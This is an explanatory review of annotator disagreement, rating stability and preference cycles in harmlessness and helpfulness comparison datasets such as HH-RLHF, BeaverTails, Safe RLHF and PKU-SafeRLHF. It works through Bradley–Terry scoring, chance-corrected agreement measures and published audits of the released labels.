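# Annotator Disagreement and Preference Cycles in Harmlessness and Ethics Comparison Data

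## What agreement, stability and cycles measure

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human choices. A worker reads two responses that a language model wrote to the same message and picks one by a stated criterion, such as which is more helpful or less harmful. In ethics research, the options are often two acts, and the question is which is morally better. Either kind of question is called a pairwise comparison, and a collection of comparisons between model responses is a preference dataset. Developers train a second model on the dataset to predict the choices, then adjust the assistant so that the second model scores its responses highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

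Comparison data works best if the annotators' choices reflect one ranking that people share. But two annotators may choose differently, and one annotator may choose differently when asked again. Choices may also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, so that no ranking fits them. These problems can be expected in judgments of harm and ethics because people hold different moral views and a response can be bad in more than one way. How common they are is an empirical question, and researchers report the results in units that can't be compared by eye.

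### From a choice to a score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a preference dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At each turn of a conversation, workers saw two responses and chose the more helpful one or, in the harmlessness part, the more harmful one. They also marked how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest binary labels of equal weight, with no ties, so the training data doesn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

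A reward model (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model) takes a message and a response and returns one number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If sA and sB are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability that the formula assigns to each worker's choice, which moves the chosen response's score up and the other's down. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry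 in 1952. It has long been used to rank sports players from their match results. Unlike those rankings, a reward model computes scores from text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

Giving each response a single score cannot represent a cycle of preferences. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. The same limit applies to probabilities. Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is sA − sB, and these differences cancel around any three responses: (sA − sB) + (sB − sC) + (sC − sA) = 0. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov give an example in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by one unit. These differences sum to 3, and scores can represent no part of this pattern. A reward model that fits such data as well as possible gives all three responses the same score and predicts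 a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair, although people clearly prefer one response in each.

Scores can fail to fit even when the majority preferences don't run in a circle. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Under the formula the odds multiply, so people should choose A over C about 84% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, the ranking is still A, B, C, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that, in general, exact scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. Developers fit the model whether or not this condition holds.

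The Bradley–Terry model is limited partly by its number of parameters. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own choice probability, but the model has only nine free parameters to fit them. Using a different S-shaped curve would not help, since Fang and colleagues note that all models based on score differences impose a common order. Skipping the separate reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, still assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out.

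### Agreement rates and the correction for chance

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out the correction that most measures share. Call the observed agreement Ao and the agreement that chance alone would produce Ae. Then

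chance-corrected agreement = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, calculates the agreement expected by chance (Ae) from how often each annotator used each label.

In pairwise comparisons where chance decides which response appears on the left, "left" and "right" should win about equally often. Two annotators choosing at random would then agree on half the items. Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. At that rate, kappa is (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26, so the annotators achieved roughly a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. With two equally frequent labels, kappa is always twice the agreement rate minus one.

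The same 63% agreement can give a different kappa when the number of labels or their frequencies change. Suppose two annotators sort single responses into "harmful" and "harmless", and each calls 80% of them harmless. They would agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), so 63% agreement gives a kappa of −0.16. With three equally frequent labels, such as A, B and "tie", chance agreement falls to a third and the kappa is 0.445. In a more extreme example from Artstein and Poesio, one label covers 95% of the items, so chance agreement is 90.5% and annotators who agree 90% of the time do worse than chance.

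Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. If every disagreement counts the same, alpha is close to the kappa-type measures. Researchers can also use a distance rule to make some disagreements count more than others. On a five-point harm scale, for example, the rule can treat 1 against 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 against 5. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distance rules produce different alphas from identical ratings, so two alphas are comparable only if they use the same rule.

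In studies with many annotators, the agreement rate also depends on how agreement is calculated. If four out of five people choose A, 80% of them side with the majority, but only six of the ten possible pairs agree, or 60%. A paper that reports agreement with the majority will therefore show higher agreement than one that reports agreement between pairs of annotators, even when the labels are the same.

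Percentages, kappas and alphas therefore cannot be compared directly in one table. For pairwise comparisons with balanced labels, the conversion takes one line. An alpha on graded ratings usually cannot be converted to a percentage without the raw data.

The threshold for good agreement is partly a convention. Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted but disputed threshold. In a balanced pairwise comparison, it corresponds to agreement on 83.5% of items. They read low agreement as a sign that some annotators are wrong or that the labelling scheme does not suit the data. On moral questions, low agreement can also mean that the labels correctly record different views. High agreement does not prove quality, since two observers can share a prejudice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes a similar point about scores: a general liking for concise answers or familiar formats fits the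 Bradley–Terry model perfectly well but can still reverse the choice that people would make on reflection.

### Disagreement, instability and cycles are different things

Researchers can measure disagreement between people by having different annotators label the same item. To measure inconsistency within a person, they have to ask the same annotator the same question more than once. They can report the result as response stability, the share of repeated presentations on which people give their own most frequent answer, or as the switch rate, the share of answers that differ between two occasions. The two are easy to confuse. Someone who picks A on 80% of presentations, independently each time, has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%, but gives different answers on any two given occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

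Cycles require at least three options and a choice between every pair. Three options form a cyclic triad when A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. A dataset with only two responses per message contains no triads, so researchers cannot count cycles in it directly, even if the annotators' preferences are cyclic.

Agreement, stability and cycles don't determine one another. Two annotators with opposite, fixed rankings never agree, but neither changes an answer or produces a cycle. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that decide who gets priority for housing or emergency care, gives two more cases. A judge who draws up a random ranking each morning and keeps to it all day produces no cycles but gives different answers the next day. A judge who gives the same circular answers every time is perfectly stable, and a group of judges who all gave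 those answers would agree on everything. Among the three models tested, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen produced the most repeatable rankings.

Pooled choices can form a cycle even when every ranking behind them is consistent. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who offers his adviser two of three meeting places at a time. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. She always chooses the place nearest her classroom, but she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent each day, and the cycle appears only in the totals. If the three days were three people, each with a consistent ranking, their majority choices would form a collective cycle. Laboratory tests of transitivity need statistics that can distinguish such shifting rankings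 from real cycles.

Real cycles are also possible. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives the standard mechanism, in which options have several aspects and different aspects decide different comparisons. An annotator might choose between A and B by how dangerous the information is, between B and C by how insulting the tone is, and between C and A by whether the response lectures the user. If these choices form a cycle, the same cycle will appear when the annotator repeats the comparisons.

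### How many cycles noise alone produces

Some cyclic triads appear even when nobody has circular preferences. Comparing three items in pairs takes three choices, which can come out in eight ways. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. An annotator who flips a coin for every choice therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time.

Few annotators are as bad as a coin. Suppose there is one true ranking, A above B above C, and the annotator gets each choice wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A cycle can arise if the annotator gets only A against C wrong, which has probability (1 − e)(1 − e)e. It can also arise if A against B and B against C are both wrong while A against C is right, which has probability e × e × (1 − e). The two add up to

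expected cyclic share = e(1 − e)

In *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) derive the same quantity for any number of options, with half of it for each direction around the cycle.

Agreement is easier to observe than the error rate e. Two annotators of this kind agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = 1 − 2e(1 − e). The expected cyclic share can therefore also be written as (1 − a)/2, so agreement data alone are enough to predict how many cycles noise should produce.

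| Error rate per choice | Agreement rate | Kappa, balanced labels | Expected cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 4.75% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 9% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 16% |
| 24.5% | 63% | 0.26 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 25% |

If annotators agree 63% of the time, ordinary mistakes would be enough to explain a study's finding that 18% of triads are cyclic.

The forecast's weakest assumption is that every pair is equally easy to get wrong. People confuse two responses of similar harmfulness far more often than they confuse a mild one with an appalling one. This affects the cycle rate because a cycle requires either one upset between the options furthest apart or two upsets between neighbours. If annotators get neighbouring pairs wrong 30% of the time, under the Bradley–Terry model they get the outer pair wrong about 15.5% of the time, and average agreement over the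 three pairs is again 63%. The formula (1 − a)/2 then predicts 18.4% cycles, but the actual share is 15.2%. If nobody ever gets the outer pair wrong, the formula predicts 14% and the actual share is 9%. In cases like these the equal-error baseline is too high, so a researcher who relies on it may dismiss some real cycles as noise.

Differences of opinion also raise the baseline, because they lower agreement between annotators without adding cycles to any one annotator's choices. The better input is therefore how consistently one annotator answers a repeated question. Errors that annotators share have the opposite effect, raising agreement and making the baseline too low.

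Counting cycles by direction gives information that the total does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model both directions are equally probable, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) sets out, so a clear surplus in one direction is evidence against a single score per option. It does not by itself establish circular preferences, because the equal-error annotator also favours one direction. Regenwetter and colleagues are sceptical of cycle counts altogether. They imagine a person who ranks 102 objects, numbered from 0 to 101, with higher numbers better, but departs from that ranking on a single pair. That departure produces one cycle if object 0 beats object 2, but 100 cycles if object 0 beats object 101.

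## Agreement recorded when harmlessness and helpfulness comparisons were collected

Two Peking University projects recorded annotator agreement separately for harmlessness and helpfulness while building their preference datasets. Annotators agreed on 61% of harmlessness comparisons in one project and 67% in the other, and in both they agreed slightly more often on helpfulness. Anthropic's rate for HH-RLHF, about 63%, covers both criteria together and measures how often crowdworkers agreed with researchers rather than with each other.

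### Anthropic's 63%

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers no definition of harm and mostly let them use their own intuitions, because the aim was to test training techniques rather than settle what "harmless" means. For the harmlessness data, workers did red teaming, trying to provoke bad behaviour by, for instance, asking for help with a bank robbery or steering the model towards toxic language. They then continued the conversation from the response they had picked as more harmful. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with ordinary writing and advice and continued from the better response.

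Helpfulness conversations therefore tend to improve as they go on, while red-teaming conversations get worse. Late in a red-teaming conversation, a worker may well be choosing between two harmful responses, which is a different task from telling a harmful response from a harmless one. Bai and colleagues came to think that this design made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised other developers to have workers pick the response that moves the conversation in the better direction.

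They also did not select workers for agreement. They recruited experienced US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. They then judged those people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and banned only a few for very poor work. They hoped that varied data reflecting many intuitions would be as valuable as a smaller dataset that was checked more heavily. If two of the prolific workers had different ideas of harm, both ideas went into the labels.

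The 63% comes from a check done afterward on about 320 comparisons from the test set. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 68%. A conversation typically contains about four comparisons, and the interval is wider if the sample includes several from the same conversation. Bai and colleagues suspected that they had drawn a poor sample, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

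They report the 63% as a single rate, with no split between helpfulness and harmlessness. They drew the test set from data with 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If the sample had the same proportions, it included about 100 harmlessness comparisons, and a separate rate for those would have been too imprecise to be much use, with an error of nearly 10 points.

The response pairs also differed between the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of several drafts, most often 16, to show workers in 52,000 of the helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 of the harmlessness comparisons. They expected workers to find it harder to identify the better response as quality rose. Lower agreement on helpfulness could therefore have come from pairs that were closer in quality rather than from the helpfulness criterion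 itself.

Agreement between researchers and crowdworkers is a poor guide to how often two crowdworkers would agree. If each crowdworker disagreed with the researchers on 37% of comparisons, independently of the other crowdworkers, two crowdworkers would agree only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²). If the crowdworkers share habits that the researchers lack, they could agree with each other far more than 63% of the time. Some shared habits are likely, because Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts and noticed that they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

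Bai and colleagues called their agreement poor compared with two OpenAI projects, one on summarising text and one on InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Neither comparison tests whether harm is harder to judge than helpfulness, because InstructGPT had no harmlessness training of the kind Anthropic added, and summarising is a different task. HH-RLHF also leaves out the weakest preferences, so the 63% agreement covers only pairs in which at least the crowdworker saw some difference.

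People do somewhat better on comparisons that researchers have compiled to have a right answer. Anthropic had an earlier test set of this kind for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues cite a report by the PaLM language model's developers that people scored 75% on it on average. Outside researchers have since examined the released HH-RLHF labels, for example in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024).

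### The same responses judged on both criteria

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of the two criteria. The method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and annotators judged the same pairs of responses on both. A difference in agreement therefore can't come from one criterion having harder prompts or more closely matched responses, as it could in HH-RLHF.

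Dai and colleagues had annotators first label each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then compared responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of the harmlessness comparisons. When annotators instead gave one overall preference, using responses from the first round of the project, agreement was 61.65%.

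With two equally frequent labels and no ties, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

Dai and colleagues don't report how many comparisons the rates are based on, so it is unclear whether the 2.5-point gap is real. If two people had labelled 1,000 pairs on each criterion, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 4 points, and chance could easily explain it. The gap would be statistically significant with about 2,750 pairs per criterion.

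That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they were not. Each prompt had three to six responses, and six responses form 15 pairs. One ambiguous response affects five of those pairs, so the study would need more than 2,750. But the annotators judged the same pairs on both criteria, and if some pairs are hard on both, the estimate of the gap is more precise than the calculation suggests. Provided the sample was not very small, the result is reasonable evidence against a large difference between harmlessness and helpfulness, but it does not establish a small one. The drop to 61.65% is easier to distinguish from noise. It would take about 740 pairs in each condition to distinguish that rate from the safety rate and about 320 to distinguish it from the helpfulness rate.

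The project also recorded a much higher figure, 90%, but this was the minimum agreement required between annotators and researchers. Dai and colleagues hired about 70 of some 200 candidates, choosing those who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers then inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels.

These figures are hard to reconcile with 67% agreement between annotators. Two annotators who each match the researchers on 90% of two-way choices must agree with each other on at least 80%. The most likely explanation is that inspectors who see a finished label approve it if it is defensible, even when they would have chosen differently without seeing it. The 90% may also include the safety labels, which are easier to agree on. In either case, the 90% figure is not a substitute for having two people label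 the same pair independently.

### Why one overall question lowers agreement

Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal consequences, while the other gives a fuller and better organised answer. Two annotators can agree that the refusal is safer and the other response is more helpful, yet disagree about which is better overall because they give different weight to safety and to following the request. When safety and helpfulness are separate questions, annotators don't have to weigh them against each other.

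By a rough calculation, the drop could be explained if the two criteria favoured different responses in a third of the pairs. If annotators split evenly on those pairs and agreed about 68% of the time on the rest, as they did on the separate criteria, overall agreement would be 62%, close to the observed 61.65%. The real share of conflicts may be higher, because annotators should find it easier to agree when both criteria favour the same response.

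This explanation fits a second observation by Dai and colleagues. When annotators gave only an overall preference, the researchers' approval rate fell from at least 90% to below 80%. The annotators evidently didn't always weigh safety against helpfulness the way the researchers did.

But separating the criteria doesn't remove the conflict between them, because the developer still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety when training the assistant. In Safe RLHF, the researchers set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. The higher agreement shows that people answer the separate questions more alike, but it doesn't show that they agree on what an assistant should do.

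Some of the gain may also depend on training. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers could struggle to separate the two criteria. Someone may be reluctant to call instructions for making a drug "helpful", even when the rules define helpfulness without regard to harm. The researchers wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the difference between the two rankings. Without such guides, workers might consider safety when judging helpfulness, and agreement might rise less.

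### BeaverTails: a yes-or-no label and a comparison

Dai and colleagues took their two-stage procedure from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset from an overlapping team. Its prompts come mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and its responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. In its larger release, crowdworkers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons, 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, and 81.68% of labels marking a single response as safe or unsafe.

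The gap between the two comparison criteria is only 1.5 points here, and distinguishing it from chance would take about 8,300 independent pairs per criterion. Ji and colleagues may well have had that many pairs with two labels, since the release contains 361,903 comparisons on each criterion. The gap is in the same direction as in Safe RLHF, but the two results are not independent confirmations because the projects shared authors, a labelling method and many prompts.

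The contrast with the yes-or-no label is much larger. Crowdworkers called 55% of the responses unsafe and 45% safe, so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 51% of the time. Their actual agreement was 81.68%, which gives a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.22 for harmlessness comparisons. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well on which responses were unsafe, but much less on which of two responses was worse.

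Part of the reason is that even when annotators agree on what counts as unsafe, both responses in many pairs fall on the same side of that line. If a prompt asks how to steal a car and both responses offer a method, both are unsafe. The safety label doesn't capture degrees of harm, so the annotator must decide whether the more detailed method or the more violent one is worse, and a list of 14 categories doesn't rank them.

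Ji and colleagues also imposed a rule that should have raised agreement on harmlessness. Annotators saw the safety labels before ranking and always had to rank safe responses above unsafe ones. If they had all worked from the same labels and followed the rule, they would have agreed on every mixed pair, meaning one safe and one unsafe response. Even if they ranked all other pairs at random, 60.91% agreement would then allow at most 22% of pairs to be mixed. Pairing responses at random would make about 49% of pairs mixed.

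Responses to the same prompt are probably similar, which would reduce the share of mixed pairs. The annotators may also have seen different safety labels for the same response, or Ji and colleagues may have calculated agreement before enforcing the rule. If the rule was in force, agreement on pairs that required judgment was lower than 60.91%.

Annotators ranked several responses to a prompt, and Ji and colleagues derived the pairs from that ranking. One person's ranking can't contain a cyclic triad, even if the same person would have chosen in a circle when shown two responses at a time. The procedure therefore hides both cycles caused by mistakes and cycles that reflect real preferences. At agreement rates of 61% to 67%, the equal-error calculation predicts that mistakes alone would produce cycles in 17% to 20% of triads if each pair were judged independently.

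### Labels made with GPT-4's help

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of 82% to 88% in a third dataset from Peking University. The team found that annotators still labelled inconsistently after extensive training, so they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, analyse each response and suggest labels. The annotators saw these suggestions before choosing their own labels.

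Ji and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, with the researchers 83.8% and with the quality control team 85.1%. The project manager and the researchers agreed most often, at 88.2%. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Ji and colleagues don't report agreement between two crowdworkers or separate helpfulness from harmlessness, so these results can't be used to compare agreement on the two criteria.

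Showing annotators the same suggestion raises their agreement even if it doesn't improve their judgment. Suppose two people working alone would agree with each other, and with GPT-4, on 62% of comparisons. If each simply accepts GPT-4's answer on 78% of the comparisons, chosen independently, their agreement rises to 85%. The actual annotators may have read the suggestions critically, and GPT-4's analysis may have pointed out facts they would have missed. The agreement rates alone are not enough to tell better judgment from deference.

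The inspection rules would also have raised the recorded agreement. GPT-4 checked 20% of the labelled data and passed batches that reached 80%. Human inspectors then checked 10% and required 85%. Batches that failed GPT-4's check went back for new labels. The crowdworkers' agreement rates with GPT-4 (82.3%) and with the quality control team (85.1%) are both just above these thresholds. If Ji and colleagues calculated the rates from accepted batches, they partly reflect the thresholds.

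The guidelines also settled many choices in advance. For helpfulness, annotators had to consider accuracy first, then the amount of relevant information, then how well the response followed instructions. If two responses contained the same information, they had to choose the shorter one. Two annotators who apply such a rule can agree on an answer that neither would have given without it. This helps a developer who wants consistent labels, but it makes the labels a poorer measure of how much people's own views differ.

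### Disagreement in general chat data

Annotators disagree about ordinary chatbot responses too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the individual labels behind two datasets of mostly real user requests in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. They could rate either response slightly or significantly better, or call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair.

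They report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Their kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. If one annotator finds response A significantly better and another finds B significantly better, they are four steps apart on MultiPref's scale, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step difference. Two annotators who prefer the same response with different strength also lower this kappa slightly, although an ordinary agreement rate would count them as agreeing. The two values therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.33 calculated above for harmlessness in Safe RLHF, because that figure ignores strength.

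Zhang and colleagues also counted how many pairs produced opposing preferences, leaving out those where everyone expressed a tie or only a slight preference. Opposing preferences occurred in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. This percentage rises with the number of annotators per pair. If each of four annotators has a 12% chance of dissenting, 40% of the pairs will include a disagreement, although any two annotators will agree on 79% of them.

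Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of the MultiPref disagreements they classified involved refusals on safety grounds, compared with none in HelpSteer2. In one example, the prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejected the idea while the other listed methods. A choice between two different refusals was a factor in 20% of the MultiPref disagreements, and a choice between a refusal and a compliant answer was a factor in 5%. People can evidently agree that an assistant should decline a request and still disagree about how it should do so.

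Style was a more common cause of disagreement. Annotators disagreed over response length in 38% of the classified MultiPref cases and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, though some cases had more than one cause. HelpSteer2's higher kappa is therefore weak evidence that agreement is easier without safety disputes. Preferences in the two datasets were also collected in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate agreement rate for safety-related prompts.

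As another general reference point, *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators' scores were consistent with those of domain experts about 70% of the time, compared with about 64% for a group of AI annotators. Like Anthropic's 63%, these figures compare annotators with an outside standard. Two annotators who each match the experts on 70% of two-way choices, with independent errors, would agree with each other on only 58%.

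### How collection methods change the rate

The table includes a kappa only where the reported percentage can be converted to one. For the comparisons, the conversion assumes two equally frequent labels and no ties.

| Source | Who was compared | What they judged | Reported agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness together | About 63% | 0.26 |
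| Ji and colleagues, BeaverTails | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness | 62.39% | 0.25 |
| | | Harmlessness | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| | | One response: safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| Dai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| | | Harmlessness | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| | | Overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Ji and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Staff in different roles and GPT-4 | Labels made with GPT-4's help | 82.3–88.2% | – |
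| Yan and colleagues | Annotators and domain experts | Scores of responses | About 70% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Annotators | General preference, with strength and ties | Weighted kappa only | 0.268 (weighted) |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Annotators | General helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa only | 0.389 (weighted) |

Annotator agreement differs more between BeaverTails and Safe RLHF than between harmlessness and helpfulness within either project. Agreement was 5.6 points higher in Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 6.6 points higher on helpfulness, even though the projects used the same labelling method. Comparing Safe RLHF's harmlessness rate with BeaverTails' helpfulness rate would therefore suggest that annotators agree more easily on harmlessness, although each project found higher agreement on helpfulness.

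The quality of the responses may explain some of this. The first release of BeaverTails used responses generated at a high temperature, which makes a language model's choice of words more random. PKU-SafeRLHF later noted that high temperatures could produce garbled or meaningless text. Annotators are less likely to agree on which of two responses is worse if they can't tell what either one means. Safe RLHF used lower temperatures, and PKU-SafeRLHF went further by filtering out garbled text and deliberately pairing responses that differed, which should have made its comparisons easier still.

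Close pairs have a large effect on the agreement rate because annotators agree on them only about half the time. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are near ties with 50% agreement, and annotators agree on 66% of the rest. Dropping the near ties would raise the overall rate from 62.8% to 66%, even though the annotators' judgments stayed the same. The projects had different rules for excluding pairs. Anthropic removed comparisons with the weakest preference, Safe RLHF allowed crowdworkers to mark pairs as invalid, and PKU-SafeRLHF told them to withdraw pairs that were nearly identical or purely a matter of taste. These rules alone could account for a difference of two or three points between datasets.

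Allowing ties, by contrast, lowers the agreement rate. When neither response is better, two annotators who must pick one will agree half the time by chance. If each instead calls a tie half the time and otherwise picks at random, they will agree on only 37.5% of such pairs. The rate falls because they have three answers to choose from instead of two, not because they are less consistent.

Some of the agreement rates are surprisingly similar given the differences in annotator training. Anthropic's crowdworkers used their own idea of harm and were not selected for agreement. The Peking University annotators had 14 harm categories and written guides, and those who worked on Safe RLHF had also passed a test against the researchers' answers. Yet their harmlessness rates of 61% and 67% are close to Anthropic's 63%. This is not a controlled test of training, because the Anthropic figure includes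 helpfulness comparisons and measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. Still, the similarity makes it doubtful that a written definition of harm is enough to bring agreement on harmlessness comparisons close to the 82% that annotators reached on the safe-or-unsafe label.

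## Relabelling and error audits of released harmlessness data

The released HH-RLHF data has only one label for each comparison, so outside researchers can't calculate an agreement rate from it or tell a careless choice from a considered one. Developers had nevertheless trained more than 200 models on it by the time of *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. Auditors have since checked the labels in this dataset and in the ones from Peking University. Some re-sorted the responses by hand. Others looked for labels that don't fit those of similar texts, or that reward models would reverse.

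### Sorting the chosen responses again

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* examines the responses that crowdworkers picked as less harmful. The auditors read 400 conversations to define three categories, then labelled a random tenth of the 42,000 chosen conversations. They called a response acceptable if the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. They called it unhelpful if the assistant misunderstood the user or produced nonsense, and harmful if it answered the harmful request or insulted a minority group. Of the chosen responses, 11.8% were acceptable, 44.5% were unhelpful and 43.7% were harmful.

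These percentages aren't error rates, because crowdworkers had to pick the less harmful of two responses even when both were harmful. But few of these comparisons could have taught a model what a good refusal looks like.

Only one auditor labelled each conversation in the main sample. To measure agreement, the auditors labelled another 400 conversations twice and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. The two sets of labels had similar totals, with 184 and 183 conversations labelled unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. (The second set adds up to 413 instead of 400, so at least one number must be wrong.) These totals imply chance agreement of about 39%, so a kappa of 0.50 means that the two labels matched on about 70% of conversations. They differed on roughly 120 of the 400, despite the similar totals.

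Two readers can produce the same category totals and still disagree on many conversations, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the second reader moves 40 conversations from unhelpful to harmful and 40 from harmful to unhelpful. The second reader also moves 10 in each direction between acceptable and harmful, and 10 in each direction between acceptable and unhelpful. The totals stay the same, but 120 labels have changed and kappa is about 0.5.

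The steady totals are weaker evidence that the categories are reliable than the auditors took them to be, because two people labelling at random in the same proportions would also produce matching totals, with a kappa of zero. The totals make it more plausible that about 44% of the chosen responses are harmful, but they do little to identify which ones.

One disputed response said that the Black Lives Matter movement should be less confrontational. One auditor found this harmful and another found it acceptable. Neither seems to have misunderstood the response, so rereading it would probably not settle the disagreement. In another case, the model repeated a stereotype about gay people and then claimed not to understand the question. One auditor labelled the response harmful and the other labelled it unhelpful. Both labels were reasonable, but the scheme allowed only one category.

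### Naming a value is an easier task

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher agreement on HH-RLHF. After several rounds of discussion and trial labelling, five researchers independently labelled the same 200 items, naming the human value present in each text. They chose from a list of values drawn from philosophy and from social research on technology, and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85.

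In the full sample of 6,501 items, 37% fell under information seeking, 31% under wisdom and knowledge, and only 3% under justice and rights. Four other categories made up the rest. If the 200 test items had a similar mix, chance agreement was about 25%, and an alpha of 0.85 means two researchers agreed on roughly 89% of the items.

Two people can both label a conversation about a protest as concerning justice and still disagree about which response treats the protesters fairly. The high alpha is good evidence that people who have discussed a codebook can apply it in the same way, but not that they would choose the same response.

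Obi and colleagues had both an easier task and more preparation, so we can't tell from their result how much each contributed. But the Peking University projects also gave annotators written guides, and agreement on their harmlessness comparisons was only 61% to 67%. So the easier task probably explains much of the difference.

### Errors inferred from similar texts

Relabelling by hand is expensive. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, estimate errors without collecting new labels. They use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They assume that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, so if the recorded labels differ, at least one must be wrong.

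The neighbours serve as extra annotators of the same text. If errors are independent and equally likely for every label, the share of neighbours with matching labels gives the error rate, just as the agreement rate does for two annotators. But annotators may call harmful texts safe more often than they call safe texts harmful, so Zhu and colleagues also count matches among groups of three neighbours and solve for two separate error rates. They then rank the texts by how badly each label fits its neighbours' labels and flag the worst fits, using the estimated error rates to set the cut-off.

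*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* flagged and corrected an average of 6.16% of labels in 11 datasets. Seven of the datasets apply different labels to the same collection of online comments, which contains no AI responses, and an average of 4.1% of their labels were flagged. The other four contain conversations with AI models, and their rates were 4.46% for Safe RLHF, 6.96% for BeaverTails, 12.36% for Anthropic's red-teaming data and 15.11% for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. People did not verify all of these flags.

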